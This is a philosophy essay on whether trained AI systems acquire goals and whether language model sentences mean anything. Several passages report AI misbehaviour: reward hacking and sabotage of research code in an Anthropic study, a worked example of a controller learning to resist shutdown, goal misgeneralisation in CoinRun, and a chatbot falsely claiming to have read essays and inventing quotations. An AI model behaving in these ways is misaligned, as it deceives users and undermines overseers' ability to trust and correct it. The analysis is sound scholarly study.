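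According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial is a product of learning. Yet Butlin points out that *Explaining Behavior* had already discussed learning in artificial networks. If a manufacturer loads the values that one controller learned into ten thousand others, those others have learned nothing themselves. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests that engineers could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to become representations once the machine was at work. On Millikan's theory, the copies would have a function from the start, since the manufacturer copied the values because of what they had done.

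### Labelled pictures and rewarded moves

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, and gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the training procedure compared its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet presumably comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and causes the answer "panda" because of that correlation. So Dretske would have to count AlexNet as an agent acting on its beliefs. Butlin objects that AlexNet pursues no goal, and that having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart has a function too.

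What AlexNet lacks, in his view, is any sensitivity to the results of its own answers. Calling one picture a panda has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, each action affects the situation that the system meets next, so the system can learn to do something now because of what it will be able to do later. Butlin therefore proposes that a thing is an agent if and only if

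1. it responds differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, because it has gone through a process that involves learning, and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how its outputs lead to new inputs influences the process, which functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

The heating controller fails this test. It faces what researchers call a bandit problem. It has to find the best of several options, but its choice on one night does not affect the next night. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents.

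A small change would make the controller pass. Suppose that at four in the morning it can either start heating, which costs 0.2 in fuel, or wait, which costs nothing. If it waits, the house is cold at seven, someone touches the dial, and the reward is −1. If it heats, nobody touches the dial. The controller now uses a method called Q-learning, which changes the rule by adding a share of the value of whatever situation comes next:

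new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × value of next situation − old value).

On the first morning the controller waits, and the complaint at seven lowers the value of a cold house from 0 to −0.1. On the second morning, waiting leads to a cold house, now valued at −0.1, so the value of waiting falls to −0.009. The complaint at seven has begun to affect the value of a choice made at four. After many mornings, the value of waiting is close to −0.9 and the value of heating is close to −0.2. The controller then heats at four, despite the worse immediate result, because waiting leads to a complaint at seven.

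On Butlin's account, both kinds of training give functions to parts of a system. Training keeps or changes features according to their effects, much as selection does, and a feature that survives has the function of producing the effects that preserved it. Goals belong to whole systems, and a system has one only if we can explain some of what it does by how that helps to bring about reward over a period of time. We can explain the heating at four in this way, but not AlexNet's answer "panda".

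Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, after which it can no longer learn. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its outputs come from the right kind of process. Now suppose we record everything the pre-heating controller does and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy it. The second system would also heat at four, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent or have a goal, because its training was insensitive to what heating leads to. Any such sensitivity was in the process that produced the recordings.

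This is harder to accept. The two systems could end up with identical networks, and they would then respond in the same way if a window blew open. If a goal is a state that a system tends to reach in spite of disturbances, either both systems have it or neither does. Butlin replies that accounts based on what a system does at the moment of acting have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a game-playing program, since neither does much reasoning before it answers. But the game-playing program's moves change the screen it responds to next, so someone can push it off course while it plays and see whether it returns. AlexNet can't be tested this way because its answers don't affect the next image it receives. Artificial systems may usually get goals through histories like those Butlin describes, without such a history being what it is to have a goal.

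In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) gives a different reason for requiring learning: agency presupposes control, and a system acquires control by learning. But a thermostat controls a room's temperature without learning anything, so this too seems to be a point about where control often comes from.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of a learned goal that nobody wanted comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by rewarding them for getting the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the experimenters then moved it to random places, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

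These agents still dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, whereas an agent that had broken down would have fallen into pits or stood still. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* notes that this retained skill separates goal misgeneralisation, the name for such cases, from other failures in unfamiliar conditions. When the experimenters had also moved the coin in a small proportion of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

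Nobody gave the agents the goal of reaching the end of the level, and their designers would have preferred them not to have it. But according to the theories that best explain how learning could give a machine a purpose, the agent does not have this goal. The habit of running right survived training because it brought the agent to the coin. Without the coin, the habit would never have formed, even if the end of the level had stayed where it was. On Butlin's account the agent's goal is therefore greater reward, which in this game means coins, and an agent that runs past one is failing. The agent succeeds by arriving at the end only if a goal is whatever a system steers towards. A torpedo that sinks its own submarine likewise reaches what it steered towards but fails by the navy's standard, whereas the agent fails by a standard that comes from its own training, although the designers set up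 that training.

Recent language models provide more disturbing evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took a model trained only to predict text, gave it information about ways of cheating on programming tests, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do things the training had never rewarded, such as reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with people who had malicious aims. When they asked it to work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage that code in about 12 per cent of cases, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

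The experimenters had made the cheating likely, so the study does not measure how often ordinary training has this result. But they did not reward sabotage, and no one had asked for it. When they repeated the training with instructions that described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so it alone did not determine what the model went on to pursue. Much of the difference presumably came from the human writing on which the model first trained, in which people who knowingly break rules tend to be untrustworthy in other ways too. The sabotage would then have a human source without being any person's purpose.

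### Who chose the reward?

Someone could say that reinforcement learning only moves the designers' purpose up a level. The engineer didn't choose 19°C, but she chose to penalise complaints, and 19°C is the means of avoiding them in this house. Many researchers would find this natural. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe the widely held "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal, and count it as one of the three dogmas.

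The reward also differs from the designer's purpose. Suppose that the engineer adds a fourth setting, 12°C. At that temperature the family goes to sleep at a relative's house, so nobody touches the dial. The value of 12 stays at 0, which is higher than −0.1, so the controller settles on it and does very well at keeping the dial untouched. But the engineer wanted people to be comfortable, and she rewarded an untouched dial only because she thought the two would go together. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, researchers who classify faulty rewards call the misspecification "ontological" when the reward and the real aim use different properties to stand for the same thing.

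The objection is right about a system that is still learning. If the relatives went abroad and the family had to sleep at home, the family would complain at 12°C, and after some weeks the controller would move to another temperature. Over months, then, it corrects itself towards an untouched dial, which is a goal somebody gave it, and its preference for 12°C or 19°C is only a stage in reaching that goal.

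Once learning stops, nothing brings a system back to what its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agents had finished training when they were tested, so missing the coin had no effect on them, and they would have gone on missing it for as long as anyone ran the program. If a goal is what a system steers towards, then systems that have stopped learning are the best examples of unassigned goals. The designers' choice of reward explains how the agent came to head for the end of the level, just as a breeder's choices explain a sheepdog's eagerness to herd, but that choice isn't what makes the end of the level the agent's goal.

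### Adjusting one system and choosing among many

The claim that training gives functions to a network's parts depends on training resembling natural selection. But selection needs a population in which some members do better than others, whereas most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes a single network a little at a time.

Suppose a network has a single adjustable number, or weight, which it multiplies by its input. The weight is 2, the input is 3, and the correct answer is 9, but the network answers 6. The training procedure calculates how the squared error would change if the weight were slightly larger, finds that the error would fall, and increases the weight, say to 2.18. The network would now answer 6.54. The procedure adjusted one network throughout, whereas an evolutionary algorithm would have made several networks with different weights, compared them and discarded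 the worse ones.

Even Garson's broad version of the selected-effects theory requires a thing to have outlasted rivals, and a weight of 2.18 has not outlasted any. It is there because of the effect a calculation predicted it would have. This fits Larry Wright's older formula, which says that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, but that formula assigns functions to things that don't have them. Butlin mentions a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

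Butlin's own solution follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of functions. They include learning because it resembles selection. Both, unlike a gas leak, build up complex systems, one change on top of another, that reliably bring about certain results in varied conditions. Butlin adds that every real learning process comes from evolution or design and so has a function of its own, which makes it more reasonable to think that its products have functions too.

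The objection also has less force against reinforcement learning than against learning from labelled examples. The heating controller does try out temperatures, and 19 displaces 17 and 21 because of how people responded to it, much as with the baby's piercing cry in Garson's example. In labelled training, each example comes with the correct answer, so there is nothing to try out. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, treating reinforcement learning as a faster version of evolution's trial and error, in which successful responses survive and the others gradually disappear. He takes the comparison from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who called the process "selection by consequences".

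Even if gradient descent is not selection, the functions of a trained network need not depend on observers. The network has its weights because of how similar weights affected its errors, and this would be true whatever anyone called the process. The objection leaves uncertain only whether "function" is the right word for the result.

### Could an unintended goal be only a way of talking?

When we say that the CoinRun agent is trying to reach the end of the level, we might be speaking only figuratively, as when we say that a lawn is thirsty. Xu and Rivera's proposed measure of goal-directedness seems to support this reading, since they start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask only how well a goal describes what a system does.

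Researchers tested the idea on thousands of tiny artificial worlds, each with ten situations and four possible actions. In half of the worlds they worked out the best policy for a reward that was zero nearly everywhere, and in the other half they chose a policy at random. A simple classifier learned to tell the two apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the system where it was, and the next was how many other situations the system could reach from each one. Policies that were best for some goal tended to keep the system moving and its options open.

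This is a real difference between the policies, and it doesn't depend on who is looking. But it shows only that a system behaves as if it had some goal, not which one. In the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level describe the agent's behaviour equally well. They could separate these descriptions only by moving the coin. Separating "get to the end" from "keep going right" would need other experiments, such as a level that ends on the left.

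We would learn nothing from this kind of experiment on the lawn, because someone who believes that it wants water will make all the same predictions as someone who believes only that grass turns brown when it is dry. The two descriptions of the agent, however, give different predictions about what it will do when the coin is behind it, and one of them is wrong. Its designers believed the wrong one until they moved the coin, so their attitudes are probably not what gives the agent its goal.

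An agent can have the end of the level as its goal, in the sense that a torpedo's goal is a source of noise, without any idea of what it is heading for. Searle could still say that the agent wants nothing and has no thought about the end of the level. He may well be right, but that objection concerns intentionality, not whether the agent has a goal in this sense.

### Ends that people impose

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* holds that the ends of AI systems are as extrinsic as a bed's. It can account for learned goals with Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which is that some things must happen *if* a certain end is to come about. If the house is to be warm at seven, the heating has to come on at four. The engineer did not tell the controller to heat at four, but that goal follows from the end she imposed and the facts about the house, and it is no more the controller's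 own than the end is.

This explains the pre-heating well, but not the CoinRun agents, because passing by the coin is neither necessary nor useful for getting coins. For such cases the paper uses Aristotle's account of chance. On that account, some outcomes look purposive, though nothing happened for their sake, because separate chains of causes happened to meet. One could say that the rule for rewards and the habit of placing coins on the right met in this way, and that the agents' running to the end only resembles the pursuit of a goal.

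Chance explains how the agents came to have this tendency, but what matters is what the tendency is now. A man who takes up chess because he sat down at the wrong table in a café may still be trying to win when he plays.

The paper's other reason for calling these ends extrinsic is that an artifact has no source of change within itself. A wooden bed can burn or rot, but it does so because it is wooden, not because it is a bed. The learning controller fits this description poorly, since changing its settings in response to complaints is what it does as a controller. The paper allows that AI systems may have "self-modifying behaviour" but says this happens within limits that people set. That is true, but a dog's ability to learn also has limits, set by its genes and its breeders.

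The paper also says that users sustain an artifact's ends, but the controller doesn't need the family in order to go on holding 19°C, even though their habits made it hold that temperature. If the family moved out and left the power on, nobody would touch the dial again, and every value would creep up towards 0. The value for 19°C would stay highest, because it started highest and the controller uses that setting most, so the controller would go on heating the empty house to 19°C.

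### Preferences without needs

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and accepts that AI systems have them, but he calls these "acquired preferences", not the "inherent values" that organisms have. A living thing produces its own components and dies if this process stops, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Evolution has given it what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, which stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects a poison that could have killed it. An AI system produces answers for people but does not produce its own components. If its data centre loses power, it stops and takes no steps to restore the supply.

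Much of this seems right about the heating controller. A reward of −1 only changes a number in the controller's memory. It leaves the controller no worse off, just as a cold room leaves a thermostat no worse off. Heylighen's account of where values come from is close to the organisational account. If either is correct, reinforcement learning alone would not make achieving a goal good for the machine.

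Heylighen draws two further conclusions that do not follow so easily. He says that AI systems can at best form goals subordinate to those their users give them. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin they were supposed to get, are a counterexample, and so is the model that sabotaged the work it had been asked to do. He also argues that nothing in how people train AI systems would give them a desire for control, because people select them for usefulness. He thinks the drives to preserve oneself and to dominate others belong to things that had to compete to survive.

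But a system can learn to keep itself running simply because running is a means to more reward. Suppose the pre-heating controller, whose learning takes later rewards into account, can also switch itself off for good. Suppose too that fuel costs nothing and that people touch the dial on one night in ten. If the engineer gives the controller +1 for every night when nobody touches the dial and 0 otherwise, it can expect 0.9 a night while it stays on. Each later night counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, so staying on is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9, and switching off is worth 0. The controller will learn to stay on, and if it could prevent people from switching it off, it would learn to do that too.

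Now suppose the engineer goes back to giving it −1 for a complaint and 0 for a quiet night. Staying on is worth −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or −1, and switching off is still worth 0. The controller will learn to switch itself off at the first opportunity. The two schemes may have seemed the same to the engineer, since both make a quiet night one point better than a complaint.

So training can make a machine act to preserve itself, whatever its users want, and Heylighen is wrong to rule this out. But the example also supports his distinction between preferences and values. Whether this controller stays on depends on where the engineer happened to set the reward's zero point, and neither staying on nor shutting down is better for the controller, whereas a bird needs food to stay alive however anyone scores its behaviour.

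## A language model: are its words about anything without its readers?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces sentences that look like statements, which a heating controller doesn't do even though it can acquire a goal. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a chatbot will output something like "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which seems to be about a tower and to be true.

Engineers first train a neural network to predict text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a long list of numbers called a vector. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the token that really came next, "Paris", more probable. After training on hundreds of billions of words, the engineers usually have people or other AI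 systems rate the network's replies, and train it further to make highly rated replies more likely. When somebody asks about the tower, the software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

People who argue about a sentence produced by a language model may be asking whether the words mean anything, whose meaning it is, or whether the model has any purpose in producing them. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

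### Which Paris?

Paris, Texas, has a small replica of the Eiffel Tower. A tourist there and a tourist in Paris, France, could say the same sentence and state different facts. The difference seems to lie in which place each tourist has in mind.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from cases like this one. A woman sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her hearers could easily interpret her words in a way that makes them true. So her intention helps to determine what she has said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this applies to all words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. Even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in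 Canada. If a speaker's intentions settle which conventions apply, and a model has no intentions, then its outputs mean nothing.

They do not require a speaker to think about conventions, only to have a concept that corresponds to the word and explains why she uses it. They give several reasons for thinking that a model has no such concepts. Many tokens are not units of meaning. Engineers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. The letters b-a-t get the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant.

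That last reason holds only for the vector the network starts with. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a modern network repeatedly replaces each vector with a new one that depends on the surrounding words. The vector for "Paris" therefore ends up different in a conversation about Texas than in one about France, and this can affect what the model produces next.

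There is also evidence that such vectors carry information about places. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the approximate positions of cities and landmarks from the internal states of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary with the properties of those things. A state that varies with the location of Paris partly meets that description.

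The best argument that a language model's words mean nothing without its readers starts from an imaginary community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A network trained on that community's writing would end up identical to one trained on ours. So nothing inside a network, taken alone, can determine what its words mean, though something outside it might.

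Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers who understand the reply about the Eiffel Tower are pretending that a competent speaker produced it, much as they might read words into a trail that an ant left in the sand. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that the pretence often leads readers to the truth. On this view, the sentence lacks even the derived intentionality of ink on paper. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is less severe and compares a model's outputs to a thermometer's reading of 22°C, which is about the temperature because people interpret it that way.

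### Words that belong to everyone

The ant is a poor comparison for a language model, because its trail resembles a sentence only by coincidence. A model produces "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" because of how people have used those words. Grindrod argues from this that a model's words can have meaning. He thinks philosophers are wrong to test models against theories of how *thoughts* come to be about things. A word already belongs to a working language, so using one meaningfully may take much less than having a thought about something.

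Grindrod takes one theory from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named and keep the information associated with its name up to date. Consumers only draw on that information, as everyone alive does with the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a model is a consumer of every name it uses. It depends on people who have seen the Eiffel Tower, as does anyone who has never seen it.

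Grindrod also draws on Millikan's theory, in which speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in the same way, because the practice suits both. Millikan calls what the word does for them its stabilizing function. A declarative sentence has the function of giving a hearer a belief. It does this by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, which is why it can be true or false. It keeps this function even when nobody hears or believes it. Grindrod argues that a model's words have such functions because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use those words.

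He denies this of a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the one before, but it is hard to see why. That program would write "Paris" after "in" because people often write "in Paris", and they write it because the word is useful to them. If a word's history is what counts, the simple program also produces English words, even when the result is nonsense.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) recommend a low standard of this sort. They think the conventions and processes behind human language already explain why a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, without assuming that the chatbot has a mind. Even a person's words can differ from what the person has in mind. Someone who is thinking of Paris but says "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" by a slip of the tongue has uttered a false sentence.

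Conventions alone do not settle which Paris a sentence is about, but things other than intentions could. If the user has asked about France, "Paris" in the reply refers to the French city. Grindrod mentions a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that what happens later in a conversation can also determine what a word referred to. If nothing settles which Paris is meant, the sentence is ambiguous but still meaningful.

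Stone and Stojnić also describe what happened when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies contained praise for essays it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it produced the claim that it had read "every word", along with quotations of lines she had never written. We can call these outputs false only if we take them in their ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say they are false only on their most natural interpretation. But a reader who took "every word" to be a remark about the weather would have misunderstood it, and if a reader can misunderstand an output, its meaning does not come from that reader's pretence.

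A language model's sentence about the Eiffel Tower can mean something without its readers. If a printer produces it in an empty office, it is about the tower before anyone reads it. Its meaning is still derived in Searle's sense, because it comes from the people who made English what it is.

### Relations to the tower

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as an example of something that is about the world, unlike one of Alan Turing's socks. Most of their book concerns an imaginary network that scores loan applicants. They ask why its output "550" means that an applicant is a poor credit risk. They argue that the number gets its meaning from how the network is related to its surroundings and to the society that uses it, and that searching the network's weights for that meaning is like examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it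 is valuable.

Philosophers who explain human meaning in this way usually mention things a machine may lack, such as an evolutionary past. Cappelen and Dever want to remove from these explanations whatever is peculiar to humans and keep the general pattern. One resulting principle is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Most writing about the Eiffel Tower traces back to the tower in France, so text prediction would be enough to connect the model's words with that tower.

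Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a name can have many bearers. If most of the text containing "Muhammad" was written out of interest in a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when a bank's model reports another Muhammad's credit score. By the same reasoning, no model's output could refer to Paris, Texas. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this by applying their principle to the vector for "Paris" in a particular conversation instead of to the spelling.

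The other objection is harder to answer. Most effects are not about their causes, as sunburn is not about the sun. A causal connection can help to determine *which* thing a state is about, but it does not explain why the state is about anything.

### Can training give a state its own meaning?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add the missing condition by appealing to function. They start from a puzzle that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up marks and find more marks, but never learns what any of them stand for. A network trained only on text seems to be in the same position. The paper asks whether the network's internal states could still have "intrinsic meaning", which is much the same as original intentionality.

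Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state has meaning independent of readers if it has a causal connection with the thing it is about, and if the system's history of evolution or learning has given it a function that involves the world. A language model's connection can run through other people's writing, as ours with Aristotle does. The function is harder to find, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Training on answers that people have judged can supply one. If people reward true replies, training favours internal states that help replies fit the facts, and a state that leads to a false reply has failed to perform its function. They also see possible functions in tasks that a prompt sets by example, and in games whose rules a model works out from records of play. They argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for such meaning.

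Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly small amount of extra training should give a network's words meaning when the network already had most of its abilities. But small events can change functions. Moving Dennett's coin tester to Panama changed what it was for without altering its mechanism.

More worryingly, judges reward what they *believe* to be true. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that people often prefer a convincing reply that agrees with their own mistake. If so, training may give internal states the function of leading to replies that people will accept, which are usually but not always true.

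Goldstein and Levinstein think that prediction alone can do more than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, because keeping track of the world is a good way to predict text. Their main example is a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers trained a classifier to guess from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they altered the states that stood for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The network also did equally well on games from a quarter of the opening positions, which the researchers had left out of its training. Its states seem to keep track of the board because doing so improved its predictions. Since Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as a form of selection,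 they conclude that such states can have the function of representing something.

A list of Othello moves determines where the pieces are, whereas the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't depend on what people write about it. If every text had put the tower in Rome, training would have favoured "Rome".

Even so, the model's state might be about the tower. A child whose schoolbooks all put the tower in Rome would have a false belief about the Eiffel Tower, not a true belief about schoolbooks. But the child might one day act on her belief, go to Rome and fail to find the tower, and nothing like this happens to a network that only predicts text.

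If a model uses tools, outcomes in the world could affect which of its internal states survive training. Suppose that engineers train a model to book journeys and reward it only when the traveller reaches the tower. A state that leads to tickets for Rome will not survive, even if books and judges place the tower there. Access to tools is not enough, because the outcome in the world has to affect the training. A model that looks up the address on the web, but whose training depends only on whether people liked its reply, is in the same position as a model without tools.

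*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by connecting a model's states to the world if this is not evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly set aside the question of understanding. But if they are right, a machine's state can be about Paris without depending on a reader for its meaning, which many philosophers have doubted.

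### One measure for brains and machines

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves the origin of intentionality for separate treatment and applies one measure of intelligence to brains and machines alike. What matters, on this view, is whether a single finite mechanism gives correct outputs over an unlimited range of inputs. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system as

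log N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its description. A table of single-digit multiplications stores 100 answers of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01, and larger tables score lower. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length has a fixed C while N grows without limit, so its density does too. Choi says that the table memorises and the program knows. Meaning over some domain is then just the right selection and ordering of operations to give correct outputs there.

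A system that had only stored "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would have memorised the sentence. If it could also work out how far the tower is from Rome, whether it lies north of Lyon, and many other such facts, it would know where the tower is. On Choi's account, its answers would then have meaning, wherever its intentionality came from.

But outputs are correct only relative to a specified domain, as Choi accepts, and somebody or something has to specify it. The digital organisms that evolved to compute EQU would have been computing XOR if people had swapped the labels 0 and 1. If a person has to choose the domain, correctness still depends on an observer. If causes or training determine it, Choi needs a condition like those of Cappelen and Dever or Coelho Mollo and Millière. The same is true of brains, so the proposal may treat people and machines alike, but it leaves open what makes a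 state about one thing and not another.

These positions lead to different verdicts on the ways in which engineers train and use a model.

| Position | Decisive condition | Text prediction | Judged answers | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Concepts and intentions behind the words | Fails | Fails | Helps only if it gives the model concepts |
| Grindrod | The word's past usefulness helps to explain its appearance | Meets it | Meets it, but adds nothing essential | Not needed |
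| Cappelen and Dever | Suitable relations to surroundings and society | Probably meets it | Meets it | Adds more direct relations |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | A causal connection, and a function that involves the world | Fails, except perhaps in narrow areas such as games | Can meet it | Can meet it if results affect training |
| Choi | One finite mechanism that is correct without limit | Meets it if the model generalises | The same | The same |

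### Does anyone mean it?

Even if a model's sentence is about the Eiffel Tower, the model may not mean anything by it. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean. Similarly, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), even if Grindrod is right that a model exploits a connection between words and the world, it does not follow that the model does so intentionally or has any mental properties. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who pronounces French sentences by ear without knowing the language. Whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is a separate question from whether the person has beliefs.

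*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that a model cannot be committed to what it produces. One reason it gives is that software picks each token partly at random, and randomness is not authorship. This is true, but engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and it would be strange if that made the model committed. It would also hardly change the model's output about the Eiffel Tower.

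A better reason is that someone who means what she says will normally stand by it until she finds a reason to change her mind. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 research in which chatbots often gave up correct answers when a user merely challenged them. That finding is about those models, however, and later ones might be steadier.

Having a goal is different from meaning what one says, and whether a network can acquire a goal depends on the stage of training. During prediction training, as *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* explains, the software gives the network the real preceding words of each text, not the network's own guesses. No guess affects what comes next, so the network resembles the picture-sorting AlexNet, which has no goal on Butlin's account. When training rewards whole replies, each word limits what can follow and the rating comes at the end, so the network can learn to choose a word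 now to get a better rating later. By Butlin's test it could then acquire a goal, though the goal would be to get a good rating, not to help anyone learn where the tower is.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether models have goals in the ordinary sense. In one bargaining game, a version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had already received offers itself, which looks like planning. But small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does, and it is hard to attribute a goal to something that pursues it only under some descriptions of the task. They suggest that each conversation might contain a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variety. The reply about the Eiffel Tower is much steadier, since almost any wording of the question will produce it. This steadiness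 is some reason to think the model has information about Paris, but it is not evidence that the model wants anything.

Suppose engineers leave a model running overnight on thousands of test questions, and a program awards a point whenever the word "Paris" appears in the right place. The log contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". This English sentence is about the tower and is true, but the engineers will look only at the total score. The model may have learned to produce whatever earns points, and so have a purpose of a sort, but no one has used the sentence to tell anyone where the tower is.
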